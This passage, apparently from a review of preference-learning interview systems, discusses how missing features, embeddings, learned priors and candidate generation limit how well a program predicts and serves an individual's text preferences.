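| Last-layer reward model | About 512 | A neural network |

The difficulty now lies in describing the texts with the right features. Suppose a program knows a person's weights perfectly, but its features account for only half the variance in how much more the person likes one text than another. If the captured and missing parts are independent and normally distributed, the program will predict 75% of the person's choices correctly. With 80% of the variance, it will predict 85%. Asking more questions about the same features can't raise these limits. GUIDE addresses this problem by searching for missing dimensions, which may be why removing that search hurt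 its results so much.

Embeddings are less likely to leave out something important, but they require learning many more weights. A good prior can compensate by ruling out most combinations of weights in advance. It helps least with people unlike those it was based on, and the CAPE tests provide little evidence about such people because the researchers removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about.

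The program still has to find a good text. It can only have a language model write a few candidates, then keep the one with the highest estimated utility. If the model rarely writes the kind of answer a person would like best, learning that person's weights more precisely won't help much.

A direct test would use the same language model in every interview with real people, and separately vary the features, the prior and how the program chooses questions. Of the interview systems described here, only OPEN was tested on real people, and that study did not include random questions or a prior learned from other users.
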